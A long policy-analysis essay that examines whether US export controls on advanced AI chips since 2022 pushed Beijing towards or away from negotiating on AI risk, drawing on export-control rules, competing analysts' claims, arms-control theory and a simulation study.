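# Whether US chip controls made Beijing more or less willing to negotiate on AI risk

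## What the chip controls are and how willingness to negotiate can be measured

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. Over the same period, the two governments have started, dropped and resumed official talks on AI risks, including accidents, misuse, loss of human control and military use. Some analysts think tighter chip controls make Beijing more willing to negotiate on these risks (the pressure claim), while others think they make it less willing, because Chinese officials come to see safety proposals as a trap (the hardening claim). The controls may also have had little effect, and Beijing may have joined or avoided talks for other reasons.

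### Why chips matter

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers. Developers train it by running examples through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers, using thousands of chips in parallel. The finished model needs chips again each time somebody uses it, a stage called inference. The amount of computation involved has grown fast. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, some 10,000 times the figure for GPT-2. A developer without advanced chips can try to compensate by using a larger number of weaker ones, but this takes more electricity, time and engineering.

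Chips are also easier for a government to control than algorithms and data, which cross borders as files. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes computing power as detectable (large training runs need buildings and a great deal of power), excludable (a state can deny access to the hardware) and quantifiable (operations can be counted). Very few companies make the hardware. In Belfield's comparison, many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while each item on the international control list for nuclear technology has between 6 and 59.

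The same features make chips relevant to AI risk talks. An agreement to limit AI development would probably have to count chips or operations, and Belfield proposed allowing only countries that accept international safeguards to import the best chips. A future agreement might therefore measure the same chips that Washington now withholds. Belfield conceded that the case would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread over many distant sites, reduced the need for large concentrations of advanced hardware.

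### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which applies to "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications. A chip control consists of a performance threshold, a licence requirement, and a rule that covers goods made abroad.

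The threshold determines which chips need permission. One of BIS's main measures is total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000. Any fixed threshold gives companies a reason to design chips that fall just under it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded to each rule. After the October 2022 rule restricted its A100 and H100 chips, Nvidia produced the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later BIS changed the test to include total processing performance and performance density (the same score relative to the chip's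 area), which restricted the new models too. Nvidia then released the H20, a cut-down H100 that suits inference better than training.

Above the threshold, a seller must apply for a licence, and the outcome depends heavily on the standard BIS uses to review the application. The 2022 rule set a "presumption of denial" for most applications, under which BIS refuses by default. Some lawyers regard that as effectively a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to the more lenient case-by-case review, in which it weighs each sale. To qualify, chips must have a total processing performance below 21,000, JD Supra reported. An administration can tighten or loosen the controls by changing a review policy, without a new statute, which makes them easy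 to bargain with and explains why they have changed direction so often.

The third part of the controls covers chips made abroad. American companies design most advanced AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make them. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad still falls under US jurisdiction if it exceeds the threshold, if its maker relied on specified American technology or software (or on a plant that is itself a product of them), and if the seller knows that it is going to China. A Taiwanese factory that uses American tools to fill a Chinese order may therefore need a licence from Washington. BIS justified the rule in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) by noting that manufacturers outside the United States produce many of the chips it wanted to stop. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names specific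 companies and institutions that face extra licence requirements.

BIS cannot tell from any of this where a chip is a year after the sale. Ansari points out that the controls rely on an ability to verify the end user, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power, but do not provide it. BIS set out to close the last of these gaps in November 2026. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judges in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the controls have made limited progress in constraining Chinese AI and have sped up Beijing's drive for self-reliance. The pressure claim holds only if the controls do harm that Beijing would like to end, so the extent of that harm matters in every episode.

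### What Washington says the controls are for

The official reasons for the controls are mostly military. In the press release for the first controls, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said China was using such chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), adds that Chinese institutions were using advanced computing to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made it hard to tell a civilian buyer from a military one. In its 2023 rule of the same name, BIS put more weight on AI itself, arguing that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of such weapons. By December 2024,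 BIS was also citing dangers that come up in discussions of AI safety, warning that advanced AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks.

The controls' second aim is competitive. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) reports that at a public briefing six days after the first rules, BIS linked them to a speech by Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, on the need to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. The difference between the two aims matters for bargaining because assurances about weapons might in principle satisfy the military concern, but no promise from Beijing about safety would preserve an American lead.

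The reasons given in the 2022 press release do not include getting China to negotiate on AI risk. The claim that the controls pressured Beijing to negotiate is therefore, at least for the first controls, a claim about a side effect. It could still be true, but Washington made no public offer to relax the rules in exchange for negotiations on AI risk, so Beijing would have had to infer one.

The main turns in policy run as follows.

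| Date | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines bound for China | Tightening |
| October 2023 | BIS redraws the thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China | Tightening |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking machines | Tightening |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips | Tightening |
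| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Tightening |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Loosening |
| July 2025 | Washington signals that H20 sales may resume | Loosening |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the much stronger H200 to China | Loosening |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad | Tightening |

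The labels describe the overall direction of each step, but some steps both tightened and loosened controls. The November 2026 rule tightened access to computing power but also, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Smaller measures also went against the trend. For example, BIS added 23 Chinese entities to the Entity List in September 2025, during a period of loosening.

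Beijing's behaviour should usually be compared with the date a decision was announced, because a government can react as soon as it learns of one. BIS began withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, but Beijing had already faced the prospect of it for four months. Formal approval for the H20 came in August, after a signal in July, and the H200 rule came about five weeks after its announcement.

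### Levels of engagement

Chinese leaders do not disclose how willing they are to negotiate on AI risk, but outsiders can observe how far Beijing goes in doing so. The scale below runs from least to most.

| Level of engagement | What the record has to contain |
|---|---|
| Refuses to meet | Beijing declines, cancels or suspends talks on AI risk |
| Meets | Officials of both governments hold a session with AI risk on the agenda |
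| Sends technical officials and discusses risks | People who understand the systems attend and exchange views on specific dangers |
| Signs a shared statement | Both governments publicly commit themselves to the same words |
| Sets up a working mechanism | Officials have a standing channel with contacts, dates or procedures, and use it |
| Accepts a limit on its own AI development | Beijing promises another government not to build, train or release something it otherwise could |

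Beijing can skip levels, since leaders can agree on a sentence before their experts have met. China's domestic AI regulations, however strict, do not count towards the last level because Beijing can adopt and repeal them without negotiating. Much of the evidence comes from readouts, the summaries that each government publishes after a meeting. The two sides' readouts often differ, and when they do, it is safer to credit Beijing with the highest level that both support.

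A meeting is weak evidence of willingness because an unwilling government has many reasons to hold one. It can learn what the other side knows, look responsible to third countries, create goodwill before a summit, or complain about chip controls. Accepting a limit on its own AI development is stronger evidence, because a government with no interest in a bargain would rarely give up something of military and commercial value.

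Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that a government ready to bargain would agree to a first meeting 95 times in 100 and accept a limit 20 times in 100, while a government with no such intention would agree to meet 70 times in 100 and accept a limit once in 100. A meeting multiplies the odds that the government is ready by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, so an observer who began at even odds moves only to 58 per cent. Acceptance of a limit multiplies the odds by 20 and moves the same observer to 95 per cent. On these figures, a refusal to meet is stronger evidence than a meeting, because it lowers the observer's estimate from 50 to 14 per cent, provided that nothing else explains the refusal.

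At the top of the scale, a promise to accept a limit deserves more weight if outsiders can check it, even crudely, because a government gives up much less by accepting a limit that nobody can check. The means of checking are immature. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as counters built into chips to record how much computation they perform, are the furthest from ready. One estimate Ansari cites is that the devices would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Until then, compliance would have to be judged largely from declarations and rough indicators such as a data centre's power consumption.

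### Testing for cause

Even a clear rise in engagement after a chip rule would not show that the rule caused it. There are too few episodes for statistics, so the practical method is process tracing, which political scientists use to test a causal claim within a single case. They list the steps the claim implies and check whether the record shows them in order. Under the pressure claim, Washington tightens the controls, Chinese officials treat the loss as serious and then connect it with AI risk, perhaps by asking for relief in return for talks, and Beijing then engages at a higher level than before. The hardening claim starts the same way, but then Chinese officials should describe safety proposals as part of an effort to hold China back, and Beijing should refuse talks, send lower-ranking people or demand chip concessions first. Some evidence can only rule a claim out. For example, if Beijing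 agreed to talks before a rule appeared, the rule didn't produce the agreement. Other evidence is hard to explain in any other way, such as an official citing chip controls as the reason for cancelling a session. The middle steps mostly happen in private in Beijing, and public statements are an imperfect substitute because governments also give reasons that suit them.

Loosening the controls helps test whether they make Beijing more or less willing to negotiate. If pressure works, loosening should generally reduce Beijing's interest in talks, unless Beijing gave something on AI risk to get it. If controls harden Beijing's position, loosening should increase its interest. Both claims can also be right, since controls could make meetings more frequent but a binding limit less likely.

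Other causes could produce the same evidence, and each case has to account for them. One is a leaders' summit, since officials preparing for it look for something to announce and a line on AI risk commits them to fairly little. Chip decisions can coincide with summits. The November 2026 rule came out in the week that President Trump was due to visit China, as reported in Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026), so timing alone cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of the visit. Another is Washington's own willingness to talk. If no American official asked for a meeting, the absence of one is very little evidence of Beijing's attitude.

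A new AI model can make the dangers of AI look nearer to both governments at once, or change their estimates of who is ahead. In January 2025, the US issued the AI Diffusion Rule and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that surprised American investors and officials. Anything Beijing did that spring could have been a response to either.

The trade war's effect is harder to separate out because it influences both chip policy and diplomacy. In July 2025, BIS dropped a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. The Congressional Research Service also notes reports that BIS held back other controls during tariff talks. A trade truce might therefore both loosen chip rules and make Beijing friendlier, without either change causing the other.

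Disputes over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, can stop US-China talks on almost any subject. In August 2022, China suspended or cancelled several channels with Washington, including military ones, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. This was two months before the first chip controls, so the limited contact that autumn had a cause that predated them.

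## Why pressure might bring Beijing to the table, and why it might not

### The pressure claim

Chris McGuire worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department and later led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council. Just before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argued that Washington should talk to Beijing about AI safety while tightening chip controls as far as it can.

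McGuire accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used an AI model to develop a biological weapon, but thinks Chinese leaders worry far more about falling further behind the United States. In spring 2026 McGuire put China about eight months behind, a gap that Beijing believed it could close. Any limit on AI development would make closing it harder, so McGuire expects Beijing to refuse one, or to sign and then cheat. McGuire also expects Beijing to use talks to seek better technology, and interprets the Chinese delegation's complaints about chip controls in 2024 as an attempt to do so.

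Tighter controls are supposed to make Beijing more willing to negotiate. McGuire expected China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Chinese companies make up part of the shortfall by buying American chips, renting them through the cloud, smuggling them, or making their own with American equipment. McGuire estimates that if Washington closed those routes, the American lead could grow from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Beijing would then face American systems that threatened its security and that it could not match, so a deal that put even modest limits on American AI would start to look attractive. Beijing would also be more likely to keep its word, because it would fear that Washington would use its better models to catch cheating.

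The argument that pressure could bring Beijing to the table requires Beijing both to lose hope of catching up and to fear what American AI can do. Without that fear, it would have little reason to negotiate even if it had lost hope. If it felt threatened but still hoped to catch up, it might race harder instead.

McGuire would leave export controls out of the talks altogether rather than trade chips for safety. The controls would work by worsening Beijing's position if it made no deal. In 2024, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had published a version that added a reward. Under his plan, a coalition of democracies would block its rivals' access to chips and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined its side. The rivals would eventually be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* quotes and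 criticises this plan.

McGuire's own historical example doesn't fit the argument well. By McGuire's account, American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and nine months later the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. McGuire argues that waiting for an equivalent disaster with AI would be reckless, and that a large American lead could frighten Beijing without one. That may be so, but the Cuban case is evidence that fear on both sides can lead to agreement, and a widening American lead would frighten only Beijing.

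### What would count against the pressure claim

On McGuire's account, Beijing bargains in good faith only after a large gap has opened. In spring 2026 the gap was eight months, and Washington had spent most of the previous year loosening its controls. Poor results from AI risk talks up to then therefore don't refute McGuire's claim, or support it, since the hardening claim predicts poor results too. It helps to say in advance what evidence would count against McGuire's claim, because its supporters could otherwise blame any failed talks on too little pressure.

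If the US held a lead of eighteen months or more, Chinese officials acknowledged it, and Beijing still refused any limit for the next year or two, that would most directly refute the claim that a wide gap brings Beijing to the table. McGuire holds that an effective agreement is out of reach while Beijing thinks it can catch up, so if Beijing accepted a limit while the gap was still narrow, and kept to it, that would show that a wide gap is unnecessary. Beijing might also respond to a widening gap with more spending on its own chips, more theft, or a threat to Taiwan's chip factories, without ever negotiating.

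Critics mostly dispute the premise that controls can produce so large a gap. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smugglers get round the controls and that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, which need fewer chips. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model at far lower cost than its American competitors. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, also doubt that export controls can stop frontier AI from spreading. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, although a gap in test scores is hard to convert into a lead in months.

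McGuire replies that Washington chose to leave the loopholes open and could close them. If so, the record of leaky controls is a poor guide to what strict ones would do. Even Chatham House accepts that the controls have restricted the computing power available to Chinese companies. No one has yet tested whether strict controls could add ten months or more to the American lead.

A larger lead could also make Washington less willing to deal. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which both countries would declare and monitor large training runs. Daley argues that if a lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the country that is behind may welcome such monitoring, but the leader has no incentive to join. McGuire explains why Beijing would want limits on American AI once China was two years behind, but says much less about why Washington would grant them.

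### The hardening claim

Paul Triolo, a technology industry analyst, set out the opposing case in The Cairo Review in mid-2025. He argues that American policy has blocked progress towards an international system for AI safety, because no global rules can work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. Washington has also blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which makes it harder for them to attend the international conferences where researchers discuss safety. Triolo expects each government to put its own companies first if it thinks the other is about to win, and to lose interest in any agreement to slow down. He recommends that Washington consider relaxing some controls, such as those on chips for inference, to build confidence. *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (Graylin and Triolo, 2025), an earlier article, had already criticised the idea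 of a race that one country could win.

Chip controls could most directly lead Beijing to refuse negotiations by making it suspicious of US safety proposals. Washington has justified the controls as protection against dangerous uses of AI, so Chinese officials may suspect that safety rules proposed in similar language serve the same purpose. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July, according to the same column, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control but also objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly writes in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*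 (2026) that Americans increasingly treat technological competition with China as a matter of national security and less as one of innovation.

The writer Zilan Qian argues that Americans damage the cause of safety inside China when they call export controls "AI safety". *Export Controls Are AI Safety* reports this argument but rejects it, holding that the controls do serve safety but that their supporters explain them badly. Even if that is right, a Chinese official could easily mistake a genuine safety proposal for a trade restriction.

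The controls could also make Beijing less willing to negotiate through their effect on Chinese domestic politics. Every new restriction strengthens the officials and companies who say that China must make its own chips. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls reinforce the incentives behind China's pursuit of AI because they deepen the dependence that drives it. Critics of the controls seldom explain why this would lead Beijing to refuse to negotiate. Presumably, a government that has spent heavily on domestic chips will resist limits on using them. It will also value access to American chips less as its own improve, which leaves Washington with less to offer.

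Third, pressure affects the terms of any deal. If both countries froze AI development today, the United States would stay ahead, and the wider its lead, the worse China's position would be under the freeze. McGuire provides some of the best evidence that Chinese strategists think this way, citing Chinese military writers who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. These writers also believe that arms control concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire takes this as a reason to increase the pressure on Beijing, but it could equally be a reason to expect Beijing to find limits least appealing when it is furthest behind.

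There is also evidence against a strong form of the hardening claim. McGuire says that the Chinese government has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls made Beijing unwilling to talk. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which Triolo attended, China presented a new network of organisations working on AI safety, more than two years after the first controls. Any hardening must therefore have affected what Beijing would agree to with Washington more than its general interest in AI safety. The hardening claim would be seriously weakened if Beijing accepted a limit soon after controls were tightened, with no chip concession in return, or if a long period of looser controls did not change how Chinese officials described safety proposals.

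### The view that chips matter little either way

A third group of analysts expects each government to do what it thinks is in its own interest on AI safety, whatever happens to chip policy. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". Beijing would test its models for dangerous abilities because a disaster would hurt China, and Washington would do the same for its own reasons. Talks would let the two sides share methods and see how seriously the other took a given risk. Sheehan suggests that if a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Washington should probably want even an adversary to use it.

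MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, take the same approach and criticise McGuire for treating the talks as arms control. They think experts from the two governments should exchange information on a short list of technical risks, without either side making concessions. Like McGuire, they would keep chip controls off the agenda, but they also warn Washington against using safety talks to press China to give up open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Beijing would see that as a disguised attempt to hold its companies back.

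Rivals have cooperated out of self-interest before. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation. Washington benefited from fewer Soviet accidents, and the device was simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

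However, these writers are mainly giving advice, and their advice to keep the two subjects apart is not evidence that governments do so. Sheehan advises Washington to walk away if Chinese officials want only looser chip controls in return for action on safety, which implies that they might. Bucknall and colleagues observe that the chip controls have affected the two governments' cooperation on AI. The third position is most convincing for exchanges of information, where neither side gives up much. It hardly addresses a binding limit, which Sheehan thinks is probably out of reach for now.

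### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple inequality shows how the pressure and hardening claims can start from the same facts and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose that Beijing accepts a deal on AI risk if

(1 − s) × R + c > L

Here R is the value to Beijing of the risk reduction the deal promises, including any limits on American AI. The term s, between 0 and 1, is Beijing's suspicion that the offer is a ploy, which lowers the value of that promise. The value of any chip concession in the deal is c, and L is the value of the catching up that Beijing would forgo. R is 10 throughout.

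| Situation | s | c | L | Left side against L | Beijing's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suspicion | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 > 8 | Accepts |
| Some suspicion | 0.3 | 0 | 8 | 7 < 8 | Refuses |
| Some suspicion, with a chip concession | 0.3 | 2 | 8 | 9 > 8 | Accepts |
| Some suspicion, and controls that make catching up less likely | 0.3 | 0 | 6 | 7 > 6 | Accepts |
| The same controls, but they also raise suspicion | 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 5 < 6 | Refuses |

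If Beijing is refusing, Washington can reach agreement either by loosening the controls (the third row) or by tightening them (the fourth). The last row combines the two claims, so the controls reduce L by 2, as McGuire expects, but also raise s by 0.2. That takes 2 off the left side and leaves Beijing exactly as far from accepting as before. With these numbers, tightening helps only if it lowers L by more than ten times as much as it raises s.

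McGuire's other motive, fear of American AI, would raise R. If R rose from 10 to 14 in the last row, the left side would be 7 and Beijing would accept. But suspicion discounts that gain too, because at s = 0.5 a promise to limit American AI is worth half of what it would be to a government that believed it. Theory alone therefore doesn't determine whether tighter controls make a deal more likely. That depends on how much they change each quantity, and nobody can measure the quantities directly.

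### Why rivals seldom agree to limits

Research on arms control points to an obstacle that would exist even without chip controls. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep arming when an agreed limit would save both sides money. They find it incomplete to say, as is usual, that each side fears the other will cheat, because a state can prove it is complying by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also learn other things, such as where a military base is vulnerable.

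In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other watches it. The first state keeps to a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side, the temptation to cheat, is the chance λ that a secret effort succeeds, multiplied by the gain G from success, minus the cost k of trying. The left side is what cheating puts at risk. S is the deal's benefit, which the cheat loses if the effort succeeds (because new weapons soon become obvious) or if it fails and monitoring catches it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts both losses because they come later. Better monitoring raises τ and makes cheating less attractive, so every deal needs a minimum level of monitoring to hold.

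Security also sets a maximum level of openness, beyond which the watching state learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum lies below this maximum. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, even though it had little left to hide, because it expected Washington to use what the inspectors learned to overthrow its government.

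The model predicts the most trouble when the technology to be limited looks like civilian equipment and sits close to other secrets, and when the inspected state is generally closed. Large AI data centres in China fit that description fairly well. Daley notes that one data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast China can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

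While US chip controls stand, they probably give Beijing an extra reason to refuse the monitoring that a serious limit on AI would need. An inventory of the chips in a Chinese data centre would reveal which ones had been smuggled and how well Chinese-made chips were performing, and BIS could use both facts to tighten the rules. The controls should have much less effect on Beijing's willingness to hold meetings or agree on a shared statement, because neither requires opening a data centre to anyone.

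Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, argues that a government's response to sanctions depends on how much future conflict it expects with the country imposing them. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but it still refused to withdraw. In 1992, a new Israeli government agreed to stop building new settlements after Washington had withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees. A state that expects many more disputes with its opponent worries that giving way now will weaken it later, either because it has handed over something useful or because it has gained a reputation for yielding. Adversaries therefore impose sanctions on each other more readily than allies do, but win smaller concessions. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, tested the theory statistically and found strong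 support for it.

China and the United States expect further disputes, so Drezner's theory partly supports the claim that pressure hardens Beijing's position. But he still predicts moderate concessions from an adversary when sanctions hurt it far more than the country imposing them, and minor concessions when the difference is small. A supporter of pressure could argue that strict chip controls would bring moderate concessions because they would hurt China much more than the United States.

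The theory also may not apply at all. Drezner defines economic coercion as a threat to disrupt trade unless the target meets a stated demand. Washington attached no demand about AI risk to the first chip controls, and McGuire would not attach one either. Drezner's finding applies most directly to linkage, in which Washington would offer to relax the controls in return for limits on Chinese AI. But fear of future disputes could still affect McGuire's plan by making Beijing value catching up more.

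### A simulation of the 2022 rule

In September 2026, the AI researchers Le, Bui and colleagues published *GPS-BENCH*, a simulation of how governments and companies respond to the October 2022 controls. They had language models play thirteen actors, including the US and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers and AI laboratories, the European Union, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. They gave each actor a record of its past behaviour, its aims and the lines it would not cross. They ran the simulation with two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B.

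In the first exercise, the actors tried for ten rounds to persuade one another to change their positions on the controls. They changed position in only 1 of 370 opportunities with DeepSeek and 13 of 390 with Qwen. Companies on both sides wanted looser thresholds, while American political actors wanted to expand the controls. The simulated Chinese government preferred to leave the controls in place because it could use them to justify self-reliance.

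The second exercise let the actors propose joint projects. Over six rounds they formed 77 coalitions, and none included both an American and a Chinese member. Instead, they built two rival supply chains, with a $50 billion national chip fund on the Chinese side. When the researchers instructed each actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had both American and Chinese members. Their deals included a class of weaker chips that both sides could verify and an exchange of computing power for safety commitments, but the actors never offered to negotiate over the most advanced chips.

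The results resemble the hardening claim, especially the Chinese government's use of the controls to promote self-reliance, but they are weak evidence for it. The simulation modelled the chip rule, not AI risk talks, so it cannot show whether Beijing would agree to a meeting or a limit. Both language models' training data probably covered the real events after 2022, and the models may have been repeating them. Le and colleagues also acknowledge that public records capture visible behaviour better than private negotiation, which is where Washington and Beijing would work out a deal. They attribute the difference between 0 and 37 to the instruction they gave. The simulated actors could describe a bargain between the two sides when told to look for one, but this does not show what would lead real governments to look for one.

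### What each claim predicts

The pressure and hardening claims are both consistent with poor results while the controls are tight and the American lead is modest, so loosening the controls can distinguish between them better than tightening them can. The predictions below assume that nothing else changes.

| Claim | After a tightening | After a loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure claim, general form | Beijing engages at a higher level | Beijing loses interest in talks, unless it gave something on AI risk to get the loosening |
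| Pressure claim, McGuire's version | Little changes until the American lead is wide and Beijing fears American AI; Beijing then bargains seriously over limits | Beijing may keep meeting but refuses limits, because catching up looks easier |
| Hardening claim | Officials voice more suspicion; Beijing engages at a lower level or asks for chip concessions first | Officials voice less suspicion; Beijing engages at a higher level and becomes more open to monitoring |
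| Chips matter little | Engagement does not follow the rule; it follows summits, new AI models and each government's own view of the risks | Engagement again follows those other causes |

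## The first controls and the agreement to talk, October 2022 to November 2023

Beijing and Washington first agreed to hold AI risk talks on 15 November 2023, when Xi Jinping and President Biden met at Woodside, California. BIS had tightened the chip controls 29 days earlier. That timing fits the claim that the controls pushed Beijing to negotiate better than the claim that they hardened its position, but officials had begun preparing most of the steps that led to Woodside before the new rule was issued.

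### The October 2022 rule and Beijing's response

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered more than finished AI chips, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wanted to stop China from making its own. Suppliers needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that made advanced processors or memory chips, and BIS applied a presumption of denial if the factory was Chinese-owned. Americans also needed a licence to help these factories with production. This part of the rule matters most for the pressure claim, because a country that can neither buy advanced chips nor make them has few ways to catch up.

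Beijing replied with trade measures. In December 2022 it filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, but a binding ruling was unlikely because the organization's appeals body had stopped functioning in 2019. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. In July the government announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, would need licences from August. Beijing gave security reasons for the Micron and metals decisions and did not call them retaliation, but Silicon UK's *US Warns China Of Update To Chip Export Controls* linked Chinese actions in this period to the 2022 controls.

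None of these measures concerned AI risk, and they did not stop diplomacy on other subjects. Janet Yellen, the US Treasury Secretary, arrived in Beijing for talks three days after the metals announcement.

### Whether Beijing refused AI risk talks in the first year

Beijing apparently had no official AI risk talks to suspend. Jake Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, describes the two governments' 2024 session in Geneva as the first of its kind. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023), six days before the Woodside summit, officials gave examples of the consultations they had started with China. They mentioned arms control, maritime issues, the economy and debt, but not AI.

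Neither Sullivan nor the officials on that call mention Beijing turning down an earlier American offer to discuss AI. Silence is usually weak evidence, but these officials did talk about refusals. They told reporters that they had raised military communication in nearly every conversation with the Chinese, who had been "reluctant". If Beijing had also been refusing to discuss AI, they could easily have said so then. Sullivan writes that a sentence on AI and nuclear weapons, agreed by the two presidents in November 2024, took more than a year to negotiate, so some private contact on AI must have begun by about this time.

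The lack of talks in the first year is therefore weak evidence of how the chip controls affected Beijing's willingness to negotiate. Relations were already poor when the controls began, since Beijing had suspended several channels over Taiwan two months before. Relations got worse in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese spy balloon. AI was also a minor subject in diplomacy until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Biden and Xi still met in Bali, Indonesia, about five weeks after BIS issued the first controls.

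Unofficial contacts did take place. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State, discussed with Xi the need for cooperation on AI risks in 2023, and that scientists from the two countries began a series of meetings on AI safety. Xi had therefore heard a prominent American argue for talks before the two governments agreed to hold them.

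### The October 2023 rule

By autumn 2023, BIS wanted to close the gap in the original rule that had let Nvidia sell the H800 in China. Reuters' *US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China* reported that at some settings the H800 had as much computing power as the banned H100.

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped using the speed of the link between chips as a test for which chips to restrict. It also told exporters to notify it before shipping certain chips that fell just under the new limits, and gave itself 25 days to decide whether each sale needed a licence (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). Sales to companies headquartered in China now needed a licence wherever the chips were delivered, so that those companies could not buy through a foreign subsidiary. BIS added 13 Chinese entities to the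 Entity List the same day.

Freifeld and Alper (2023), in *US warned China to expect updated export curbs this month*, reported at the start of October that American officials had told their Chinese counterparts in recent weeks to expect updated export controls around the anniversary of the first ones. The American officials did not discuss the new thresholds, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023). The warning was part of a wider effort to avoid surprises. The two commerce ministries had set up a channel in August for exchanging information on how Washington enforced its export controls, according to Reuters' *US and China agree to export controls information exchange* (2023).

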